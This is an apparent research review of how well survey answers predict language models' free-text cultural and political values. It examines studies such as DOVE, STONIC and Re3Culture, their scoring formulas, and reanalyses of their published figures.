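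Survey answers and free text can give different scores for each model but still rank the models in the same order. Suppose one model favours the couple in 90% of its survey answers and 70% of its advice, and another does so in 80% and 60%. The survey overstates how individualist each model's advice is by 20 percentage points, but it ranks the two models correctly.

### What do models do when they don't have to choose?

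The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

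The researchers gave the statements and options to ten models without that instruction. Four models, three of them versions of GPT, never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion and 63 argued both sides.

The researchers then added pressure to the prompts, up to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. GPT-3.5's answers also changed with small differences in wording. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. The models' positions changed again when they answered in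 a more realistic open-ended setting.

These models are old, and the test measures political opinions rather than cultural defaults. But Röttger and colleagues established the main objection to the survey method, which is that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side may be a poor guide to what it writes for users. Their results also contain some evidence for stability, since the two models they placed on the political map stayed in its left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, although they moved a long way within it.

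### Does free text bring models closer to national opinion?

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, applied the same idea to cultural surveys. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and the 24 items of Hofstede's questionnaire. The countries were Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. Each question came in four formats:

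| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Original options | How justifiable is abortion, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? |
| Reversed options | The same question, with 1 for always and 10 for never |
| Free text with a clear stance | "Abortion is always justifiable." What is your opinion? Take a clear stance. |
| Unconstrained free text | The same statement, with an invitation to express oneself freely |

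GPT-4o converted the free text into survey options. Its labels were about 96% accurate on 200 answers that the researchers checked.

They used two measures to compare the answers with the survey results for each country:

hard score = number of exact matches ÷ number of items

soft score for one item = 1 − |model's answer − survey answer| ÷ (number of options − 1).

The second formula applies to items with ordered options, and a model's soft score is the average over all items. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o answers as a man from Berlin and rates the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answers 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale. If the German survey answer were 5, both replies would get a hard score of 0, but their soft scores would be 0.89 (1 − 1/9) and 0.78 (1 − 2/9).

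Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match national values better when they can write freely. Averaging their published scores over the five models gives a less clear result. Each cell shows the hard score and then the soft score, in percent:

| Country and prompt language | Original options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, English | 44 / 69 | 34 / 71 | 28 / 60 | 32 / 72 |
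| Germany, German | 34 / 63 | 36 / 71 | 32 / 72 | 40 / 79 |
| Bangladesh, English | 52 / 73 | 44 / 73 | 46 / 78 | 48 / 72 |
| United States, English | 34 / 59 | 28 / 55 | 38 / 69 | 40 / 67 |

Free text clearly did better for the United States and for German prompts. For Germany and Bangladesh in English, the original options produced the most exact matches. With ten items, one answer changes a model's hard score by 10 points, so many differences between individual models amount to one or two answers.

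The table leaves out the Bengali prompts because their scores in the paper's September 2025 version appear to have been copied by mistake. For all five models, the figures for three of the formats repeat the English figures from the neighbouring column. This also affects the paper's claim that the original options gave the best match in only 20% of native-language cases on the hard score and 13% on the soft score. A third of those cases are Bengali, and another third are the American results counted again. Even without these problems, if the four formats were equally good, each would come out best only about a quarter of the time.

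The wording of the questions also changes with the format. A model that tends to treat abortion as usually acceptable can answer 8 on the scale, but in free text it might disagree that abortion is "always justifiable". The change is larger in the Hofstede items. With answer options, the model rates how important pleasant colleagues are to the person it is playing. In free text, it assesses whether they are of utmost importance "for the Germans", which is a question about other people.

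The Hofstede results are therefore hard to interpret. The researchers ranked the six dimensions by the model's scores and by the country's, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. With English prompts, the average correlation for the United States rose from 0.35 with the original options to 0.75 in unconstrained text. It rose from −0.28 to −0.04 for Germany and stayed at 0.38 for Bangladesh. They also ranked the three countries on each dimension and treated a perfect match as statistically significant, but a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six.

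Finally, every prompt told the model to answer as a 52-year-old married man with higher education from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The study therefore tests adaptation to a stated background, not defaults. It also compares each format with people, not with the other format. A model could match the survey on four items in both formats and still answer most of the questions differently from one format to the other.

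### What happens to the answers that fit no option?

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option opinion questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. The model either picked an option, explained its reasoning before picking one, or wrote a text such as an editorial, a social media post or a reply to a radio host.

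The distribution of GPT-4o's answers was slightly closer to national opinion in the written scenarios than when it picked an option. The similarity score rose by 0.04 or 0.05 in each country, for example from 0.66 to 0.70 for the United States. The uncertainty intervals overlap in all four countries, so this is weak evidence that free text matches people better.

When GPT-4o picked an option directly, under 2% of its answers were unusable. In the written scenarios, between 29% (United States) and 40% (China) took no clear side. Bravansky and colleagues excluded these answers before calculating the similarity scores, which could hide a large difference. For example, if 45 of 100 editorials support a proposal, 15 oppose it and 40 take no side, support is 75% among the editorials that take a side but 45% among all 100.

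Kabir and colleagues had far fewer unclassifiable answers, at most 7% for any country and format. Their ten-point scales probably helped, because a coder can give a balanced answer a 5. But human annotators found hedged replies hard to place on those scales, while the model coder readily scored them.

Some answers that could not be classified still recommend a norm. In one, abortion "should be left up to the individual woman", in consultation with her doctor and loved ones. This doesn't indicate how often abortion is justifiable, but the view of who should decide may be the most useful part of the answer for research on individualism–collectivism.

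Only the German and American personas gave unclassifiable answers; the Bangladeshi personas and the Filipino ones added later gave none. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the models reflected the respect for private choice in secular societies. That is possible, but the models may also have relied on a stereotype that people in Bangladesh and the Philippines have firm opinions about God and abortion.

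### Do questionnaire scores predict a model's replies?

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared two profiles of the same model. They gave eight open-weight models long and short versions of questionnaires on Schwartz's values and on the Big Five personality traits, such as conscientiousness.

For the comparison they used 104 real queries that people had put to chatbots or advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had completed the short questionnaires and said how similar each reply was to their own thinking. If people who valued tradition tended to identify with a reply, it got the label "tradition". The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply:

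score for a value = average log-probability of the replies with that label.

Averaging within each query first kept queries with many labelled replies from counting for more. A model whose most likely replies express tradition gets a high score for tradition, regardless of its questionnaire answers about tradition.

The table shows the average correlation between the rankings of values or traits:

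| | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | Short questionnaire and reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Schwartz values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Big Five traits | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires mostly agree with each other but agree much less with the free-text replies. This gap remained after adjusting for reply length. The results varied widely between models. For the long values questionnaire, the correlation with the replies ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen3 model to 0.72 for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

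Random error could explain part of this, because noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability here means how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. If the questionnaires' reliability is about 0.74, two profiles that truly matched would show a correlation of 0.31 only if the reply probabilities had a reliability of about 0.13. That would be very low, but it is possible. Song and colleagues found that replies with the same label did not get consistently similar scores. They see this as a sign that models lack stable dispositions, but noise in the measure could also explain it.

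They also tested whether people's questionnaire answers are related to the replies they identify with. They worked out the labels from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who identified more with the replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. This result doesn't show how strong the relationship should be in models, because a statistically significant link can still be weak.

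The mismatch may arise partly because models can often recognise which value a questionnaire item is about and then give consistent, socially desirable answers. When the researchers disguised the items, the answers became less consistent. Telling a model to play a person of a certain background also shifted its questionnaire answers, much as real people's answers vary with background, but produced no such shift in the reply probabilities. This is a reason for caution in studies that use personas to test adaptation. Still, the models chose among replies that someone else had written, so the study does not measure what they would have written themselves.

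### The same situation in three formats

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. It used 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. For each, a model rated possible responses separately, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer without seeing the options. The researchers tested 35 combinations of open-weight models and settings, though many produced too few usable answers for every comparison.

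They converted the results into rankings of Schwartz's ten values. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. For 14 of the combinations, they also compared a standard 40-item values questionnaire with the free answers and found a correlation of 0.04, so the questionnaire results had almost no relationship with the values in the text.

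For example, in one situation GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. In the paired choices, a different response won every time. Its own free-text answer was mainly about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Part of the drop from 0.73 to 0.43 comes from the scoring. The ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, so if the scoring model misinterprets one, the same error affects both profiles, whereas it has to interpret each free answer separately. The choice of scoring model also mattered, as one found no value in almost half of the free answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. None of the 35 combinations had enough scorable text in all four sets of situations to meet the researchers' standard, so these correlations are exploratory.

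The test that needs no scoring model gives clearer results. The typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. When researchers later offered models their own earlier answers alongside the prewritten ones, the models strongly preferred their own. That suggests some continuity, although a model may simply favour its own writing style.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested whether a model's answers to World Values Survey questions predict its attitude to everyday actions. For example, a model that rates family as very important should approve of someone who takes in their elderly in-laws. The relationship was weak, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 according to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). The models rated these actions and did not write advice, but even a poor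 match between two kinds of rating is a problem for the claim that survey answers reveal general values.

### How steady are the survey scores themselves?

A survey score can't predict free text well if the score depends on arbitrary settings. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 World Values Survey questions and had them either answer with a number or write out their reasoning first. Libovický also compared the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word with repeated answers generated with some randomness.

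The measure was the average squared difference between the model's answers and a country's, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When Mistral reasoned first and answered repeatedly, it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as another Western country. When it had the same prompt but used only the most likely words, the distance was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran. Many studies do not report which of these settings they used.

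A model that matches people's average answers may still not combine answers the way people do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate among people and across a model's repeated runs. The self-correlation distance is the overall difference between these two sets of correlations.

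This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between the models and Americans. The version of Mistral that came closest to the average American answers had a distance of 1.62, so its answers correlated with one another differently from those of any population in the study. The two axes of the values map are based on correlations found in people, which may therefore not hold in a model.

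Nguyen and Ahmad add that a score that barely varies between models can hide instability within one of them. Several models always gave homosexuality the highest possible rating, which made the item look fairly reliable overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. To get around one model's refusals, the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, and the typical ratio of noise to differences between models rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

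They also distinguish reliability from validity. A model that always rates the importance of God at 2 gives a reliable answer, but we still wouldn't know whether that rating is related to the funeral speech it writes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) paired survey questions with a job-application task for this reason, and Nguyen and Ahmad cite it as evidence that results from one cultural test often do not extend to others.

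### Where do the formats agree?

The most direct evidence that survey answers predict concrete choices comes from human respondents. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* turned the ten map items into two-option dilemmas. In one, the choice is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with holidays that employees choose. Sixty-five Vietnamese people then answered both the original questions and 30 of the dilemmas.

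People's direct answers were significantly related to their choices for six of the ten items, on at least one of two tests. The correlations were 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's independence. Abortion was significant only on the other test. Trust was significant but in the wrong direction (−0.30), so people who said that others can be trusted tended to choose the less trusting option. Only five of the ten items therefore support the method, and the result does not show whether models' answers predict their choices.

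Three small models, tested separately, leaned towards secular and self-expression values in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, and leaned further that way in the dilemmas. The direct questions may have hidden some of this lean, since 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. These results fit the pattern that the two formats agree on which way a model leans but not on how far. However, the dilemmas forced the models to choose A or B.

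Didenko and colleagues found something similar with 20 models. They varied the topic of the dilemmas and the role the model played, and for 11 models they also varied the language and the amount of randomness. Individual scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. Not every study reports a mismatch between formats. Didenko and colleagues also cite work by Moore and others that found models relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

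### Which comparisons are fair?

All the studies in this table compare formats within the same model, but they meet the other conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Same value | Same cues | Model writes freely | Common scale | No culture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bravansky and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without unclear answers | No |
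| Kabir and colleagues | Partly, as the wording changes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, with different items | Yes | No, fixed replies | Rankings only | Yes, in the main test |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the scoring model | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, ratings of actions | Correlations only | Yes, in the test of actions |
| *Scenario-based Probing* | Yes, for most items | Yes | No, two options | Yes | Yes, in the default test |

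Röttger and colleagues meet every condition, but they studied political opinions in models from 2023. Chetvergov and colleagues tested newer models on broader values but did not compare the answers with those of any country. None of these studies compares a current model's survey score on something like family authority with the advice it writes when the prompt names no culture. The mismatch is therefore well supported for values in general but less so for cultural defaults.

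### Why might the answers differ?

A forced choice between two options turns "it depends" into support for one side. Didenko and colleagues mention an earlier spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced. A forced-choice survey would have recorded a preference in all six. Adding an option for "it depends on the family" would show how much of the mismatch between survey answers and free text comes from the forced choice.

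A model may refuse survey questions on subjects such as abortion and homosexuality but discuss them when giving advice. If a researcher drops the refused questions, the survey and free-text scores cover different values. Reporting the missing answers by topic would reveal this difference.

A survey elicits the model's opinion, whereas a user asks for help. A doctor who is personally against divorce may still explain to a patient how to get one without being inconsistent. Similarly, a model could rate obedience as unimportant and still help a user who wants to obey her parents. This probably explains much of the difference for personal advice, where models often follow the user's stated wishes. Researchers could test this by rephrasing the survey question as a request for a recommendation, such as "Should my children learn obedience?"

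Scoring errors can make survey answers and free text seem to disagree even when the model is consistent, for example if a coder mistakes politeness for deference. Having people code a sample of the free text without seeing the survey answers would help, although the three human annotators in Chetvergov and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about which values were present (kappa of about 0.4).

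The model may have no general view of family authority, only habits that depend on the wording and the task. Claude's changing answers on homosexuality fit this explanation. But models usually choose the responses they rated higher, and they keep much the same order when the topic changes, which a complete lack of stable tendencies would not explain. A model may have one consistent tendency in wedding advice and another in office disputes, and an average over both would then describe neither.

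These explanations can all be true at once, and we can't tell from the existing studies how much each contributes. The first four are problems that a better-designed study could reduce. If a mismatch remained, it would be much stronger evidence that the model has no single value for a survey to measure.

### Should researchers still use surveys?

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing models with survey statistics "goes astray" as a way of assessing cultural alignment, regardless of the scores. There are good reasons not to reject the method entirely.

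Social scientists have tested the survey items on people for decades, and tens of thousands of respondents in dozens of countries have answered the same questions. No comparable collection of wedding advice exists. Fixed questions also let researchers repeat a study on next year's models without deciding again what counts as individualism. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this case for the Political Compass Test. The paper acknowledges that the test's format misses much of what open-ended answers contain, but defends the format as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several tests.

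Free text also has reliability problems, since scoring models disagree on how to rate it. Replacing a questionnaire with essays and an untested model judge could make the results worse. A survey takes little compute, so researchers can run it hundreds of times with different wordings and at least detect its instability easily.

However, the human data are less of an advantage than they seem, because they only show what an answer means when a person gives it. Someone in Dhaka who says that God is very important probably also prays, votes and raises children in ways that fit that answer. For models, Song and colleagues and Chetvergov and colleagues found that the link between questionnaire answers and free-text replies is weak or almost absent. So even when a model's survey answers can be compared precisely with human ones, they aren't a good guide to the advice it gives.

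Surveys therefore seem most useful for broad comparisons, such as whether a new model leans more towards secular answers than the last one did under the same prompts. They are a poor basis for claims about what a model will tell a particular user. To support those claims, researchers need to measure the advice itself and find a human reference for it. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* does this by comparing models' writing with people's.

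## Can models' writing be compared with people's writing instead of with survey answers?

If researchers code people's essays and a model's essays by the same rules, both results are in the same units. The advice audit had no shared units because it compared a judge's scores with rescaled survey averages. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, introduces DOVE, which uses shared coding rules to compare models' writing with online writing by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. The models are given a topic but no country, so DOVE measures a cultural default.

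### How does DOVE turn essays into values?

The researchers collected 15,213 blog posts, essays and forum answers. A language model identified a topic that each text could be responding to, and the researchers kept the 824 topics that had at least one text from every country. One topic is "the qualities of a good partner in a romantic relationship". Each tested model then wrote about the same topics.

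Next, GPT-5.2 reads a text and lists the values its author expresses, in sentences such as "The author values ongoing curiosity and pursuit of knowledge." An embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings, and each group becomes a code with a short name. The full list of codes is the codebook.

The first codebook had 1,309 codes, many of them near-duplicates such as "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety". To improve it, the researchers gave a small model the topic and codes for one text and had it try to reconstruct the text. The closer the result was to the original, the more information the codes had preserved. The program split codes that it used very often but that preserved too little, and merged rarely used codes with their nearest neighbours. For example, it merged "Altruistic Helping" and "Selfless Service" into "Prosocial Service". After four rounds, 213 codes remained.

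In simplified form, the program looks for the codebook with the lowest value of

reconstruction error − 0.3 × variety of codes within a text + 0.08 × variety of codes across all texts.

Variety here means entropy, which is highest when every code is equally common. The first term keeps information about the text. The second rewards finding several values in one text, and the third discourages spreading the same idea over many codes.

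Each text gets a share for each code. An essay by Llama 4 Maverick on how parents should manage children's use of computers got 80% for "Child Digital Safety", with the rest split between self-control and responsible parenting. A Chinese author's text on the same topic got 36% for safety and 27% for "Child Autonomy". In this pair, the Chinese author gave more weight to the child's independence than the American model did, but a single pair doesn't prove a general difference.

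The codes show which values a text endorses, but not which value takes priority when they conflict. For example, advice to respect your parents and then decide for yourself could get the same codes as advice to think for yourself and then obey your parents.

### How far apart are two sets of values?

DOVE averages the shares over all of a country's texts and over all of a model's texts, then measures the distance between the two averages. Suppose there were only three codes:

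| | Family devotion | Self-discipline | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Optimal transport finds the way to turn one row into the other that moves shares the smallest total distance between codes. Each share moved is multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose the distance between family devotion and autonomy is 1, and the distance between any other two codes is 0.5. Turning the people's row into the model's takes moving 0.4 from family devotion to autonomy and 0.1 from self-discipline to autonomy. The total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

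In DOVE, the difference between two codes is small if they have similar meanings and often appear together in people's texts. Replacing "Filial Devotion" with "Family Harmony" therefore counts as a smaller difference than replacing it with "Personal Freedom".

This balanced version has to match every last share, so a few odd blog posts could force expensive moves. DOVE uses an unbalanced version that can leave some of the difference unmatched and pay a penalty for it:

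distance = cost of the moves + 0.5 × mismatch with the people's shares + 0.5 × mismatch with the model's shares.

The program chooses the plan that makes this total smallest. The full formula also has a smoothing term that makes the calculation practical. Without that term, the cheapest plan in the invented example moves nothing between codes, because the penalty costs less than any move. The distance is then

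0.5 × [(√0.5 − √0.1)² + (√0.3 − √0.2)² + (√0.2 − √0.7)²] = 0.16.

The same two rows are 0.45 apart in the balanced version and 0.16 apart in the unbalanced one. The real distances are mostly below 0.1. The researchers convert them to a score that is 100 for identical shares and 0 for a distance of 0.1.

The researchers criticise surveys for averaging away differences within a country, but DOVE has much the same problem. If half of a country's authors wrote only about family and half only about autonomy, the country's average shares would be the same as if everyone wrote equally about both. The split would show up only as a greater distance between the two codes. The researchers acknowledge that they treat each country as a single unit.

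### Does DOVE predict anything else?

The researchers compared DOVE with five existing tests on 12 open-weight models, three from each of the four countries. They asked how well each test's scores predict performance on other tasks (predictive validity), whether the scores respond to role-play, and whether they separate similar countries from dissimilar ones. The table gives the published figures in percent:

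| Test | What the model does | Average correlation with other tasks | Change under role-play | Separation of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOVE | Writes essays | 31.56 | 5.60 | 0.89 |
| CDEval | Picks one of two options, on Hofstede's dimensions | 23.56 | 0.76 | 1.79 |
| World Values Survey | Answers survey questions | 16.20 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| NormAd | Judges whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.90 | 4.25 | −23.70 |
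| GlobalOpinionQA | Answers opinion polls | −13.05 | −1.56 | −2.05 |
| NaVAB | Picks or judges value statements | −20.77 | −1.15 | −88.00 |

DOVE has the highest correlation, 31.56%, which is only 0.32 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. A single correlation of that size across 12 models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.75. Averaging over several tasks reduces the uncertainty only somewhat, because they all use the same 12 models.

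The conference's lay summary of *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* reports that DOVE "predicted culturally related model behavior more accurately than existing methods". In the preprint, the only such behaviour is detecting offensive language. A model with values close to those of Koreans might judge insults as Koreans do, but the task also depends on skill in Korean. The result does not show whether DOVE predicts what advice a model gives or how its stories end.

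The preprint lists every model's scores, so readers can break down the average. Four of the tasks cover one country each. DOVE's scores correlate with performance at 0.39 on the Chinese task, 0.37 on the Japanese, 0.33 on the Korean and −0.10 on the American. The Chinese result depends on a single model, GLM-4-9B, which did very badly at the task, and the correlation falls to 0.02 without it.

The fifth task, D3CODE, uses English comments that people from all four countries rated for offensiveness. The published average of 31.56% can be reproduced only by pooling all 48 pairs of D3CODE results (12 models times four countries), which gives a correlation of 0.59. But most models score higher for Korea than for China on both DOVE and D3CODE, and this raises the pooled correlation without showing which model is better aligned. Calculated separately for each country, the correlations range from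 −0.55 for China to 0.52 for Korea and average about zero. Using that average instead lowers DOVE's overall figure to about 0.20 and the World Values Survey's to 0.14.

So DOVE may still predict these tasks slightly better than the survey does, but with 12 models the difference could easily be chance.

### Does the score move when the model plays a role?

In the priming test, the researchers told a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to answer as a Chinese, Japanese, Korean or American person. If DOVE works and the model can play the part, its score for that country should rise. DOVE's average rise of 5.60% is the largest of the six tests, but nearly all of it comes from one persona:

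| Persona | Change in the DOVE score for the same country |
|---|---|
| Chinese | +20.25% |
| Korean | +2.48% |
| Japanese | +1.88% |
| American | −2.22% |

The Korean persona also raised China's score (5.12%) more than Korea's. These results could mean that DOVE measures some countries poorly, or that the model imitates some nationalities poorly. People from each country would have to read the essays to find out which.

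DOVE did no better on the test of whether it separates countries. The researchers treat China, Japan and South Korea as similar and the United States as different, so model rankings for two of the Asian countries should be more alike than rankings for one of them and the United States. The difference in correlation was less than 0.01 for DOVE (0.89%), slightly worse than the survey's 0.98%. In the printed scores, the rankings for any two countries correlate at roughly 0.8 to 0.97, so a model that scores well for South Korea tends to score well for the United States too. DOVE may largely measure how closely a model's mix of values resembles the mix in human online writing in general.

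### How much depends on the coding?

When the researchers compared the texts' embeddings directly, without the codebook, the average correlation with the other tasks fell from 31.56% to 5.49%. It was 8.98% with the first, unrefined codebook and 13.16% with a simple similarity score in place of optimal transport. The low correlation for direct comparison supports extracting values first, since raw text also differs in style and subject. But these figures rest on the same models and tasks as the main result, so they have the same weaknesses.

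The choice of coder had less effect on the correlation, which was about 28% with two weaker models in place of GPT-5.2, but it changed the scores a lot. Qwen3-14B scored 59 for the United States with GPT-5.2 as the coder, 25 with gpt-oss-120b and 12 with GPT-5 nano. A DOVE score therefore means little unless you know which model did the coding.

Four Korean annotators with a background in psychology checked the codes for 50 texts, and 92% of their judgments were favourable. They also judged about a fifth of these codes redundant and a similar share not meaningful. All of the texts were in Korean or English, so the check did not test how well GPT-5.2 codes Chinese or Japanese. There are errors even in English. For an American's post about the afterlife, DOVE assigned 15% to "Time Autonomy", although the writer argued that people should believe whatever they want.

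### Whose writing do the models resemble?

All 12 models scored closest to the Korean texts, and nine scored furthest from the American ones. This seems to contradict the surveys, in which models' answers are usually closest to those of Americans or other Westerners.

But the ranking of countries changes with details of the method. When the researchers used only 164 of the 824 topics, nine of the 12 models were closest to China. When they replaced optimal transport with the simpler similarity score, 11 were closest to Japan. DOVE is therefore not yet good evidence for a Korean default or against an American one.

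The scores are more useful for comparing models with one another. For each country, they show whether models that match survey respondents well also match that country's writing. The correlation between the two sets of scores averages about 0.08 over the four countries. This fits the weak links between questionnaires and free text described earlier, although a moderate relationship could go undetected with only 12 models. The survey test, unlike DOVE, also gave the models the demographic background of real respondents.

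The reference texts are also a problem, because people who publish essays online are not a nationally representative sample. The American post about the afterlife is by someone who spent the morning in bed reading *Chicken Soup for the Preteen Soul*. The Chinese text about children and computers is written in the voice of a website editor and recommends a brand of filtering software, so it may be closer to marketing than to a parent's opinion. The researchers tried to filter out advertisements and acknowledge that their sources overrepresent people who are active online.

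The sources also differ by country. The American texts include posts from Stack Exchange, where users answer one another's questions, while many of the Korean texts come from personal blogs. If Korean bloggers write reflective essays and Americans on Stack Exchange give practical tips, a model that writes reflective essays will seem more Korean. The researchers could estimate this effect by comparing two kinds of American writing. They could also split each country's authors into two random groups and compare the groups, which would show how high people from the same country score against one another.

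### Would ranked values be a better reference?

For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on DOVE, recruited people instead of collecting texts. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, chosen for long experience of their culture and for variety in age, gender, and region or ethnicity.

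Participants completed questionnaires on Schwartz's values and Hofstede's dimensions. They then chose everyday questions they considered realistic and important in their culture, ranked the values that should guide the answer, and wrote an answer. They did this both from their own point of view and according to what they believed their community expects. DOVE cannot distinguish the two, because a blogger who praises filial duty may believe in it or may just be writing what readers approve of.

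Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's questionnaire predicts these rankings. For example, if someone's questionnaire puts self-direction above conformity, does self-direction also rank higher when they answer a question about a family quarrel? The questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had to match the participants' chosen values to Schwartz's list, and its errors would have weakened the relationship. Even so, surveys may be a poor guide to how people, as well as models, weigh values in particular situations.

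One reason is that priorities change with the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.20 against 0.15), but far less in questions about personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36). *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that shifts of this kind can be a sign of cultural competence, and proposes a way to tell them apart from noise:

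persistence = change in preferences between meaningfully different contexts ÷ change between incidental rewordings.

A model would score high if it favoured the family in inheritance disputes and the individual in career choices however the user worded the question, and low if its position changed when "view" was replaced with "thoughts". *Repertoires, Not Scores* also recommends comparing the distribution of a model's responses with the distribution of people's responses, as DOVE does.

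Developers often train models on a third kind of human signal, people's preferences between two responses. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons users gave for such choices in an existing set of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. So a user in Seoul may prefer the response with more American values because it is clearer.

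The content of an answer can be ambiguous too. A Singaporean participant and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean was concerned about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. A coder who recorded only their conclusions would treat them as having the same values.

Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to rank their values explicitly. A model judge rated the written answers as consistent with the selected values in 95.3% of cases, and the share fell to 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. But only 34.9% of the answers made the participant's ranking clear. People's writing often leaves out information that their rankings contain. This also limits what DOVE can recover from a blog post.

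Ranked values are self-reports, so people may rank the values they would like to act on rather than the ones they do act on. The questions are also not typical of what users ask. Yao and colleagues first removed questions for which models playing different nationalities gave similar answers, and participants then kept only those they rated as culturally distinctive. This selection works well for finding differences between cultures, but it will overstate how much culture matters in ordinary requests.

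Who takes part still matters. Schwartz scores differed almost as much between demographic groups within a culture (0.306 on average) as between cultures (0.354). This makes the uncertainty about who wrote DOVE's texts more serious, because a sample of young bloggers could differ from their own country nearly as much as from another country.

People's answers, together with their ranked values, seem a better reference for judging models' advice than either blogs or questionnaires. The answers respond to the same question the model gets, and the rankings help to explain them. Researchers could replace DOVE's online texts with the Re3Culture answers and check DOVE's coder against the values the writers themselves selected. They would need to add American participants before testing for an American default.
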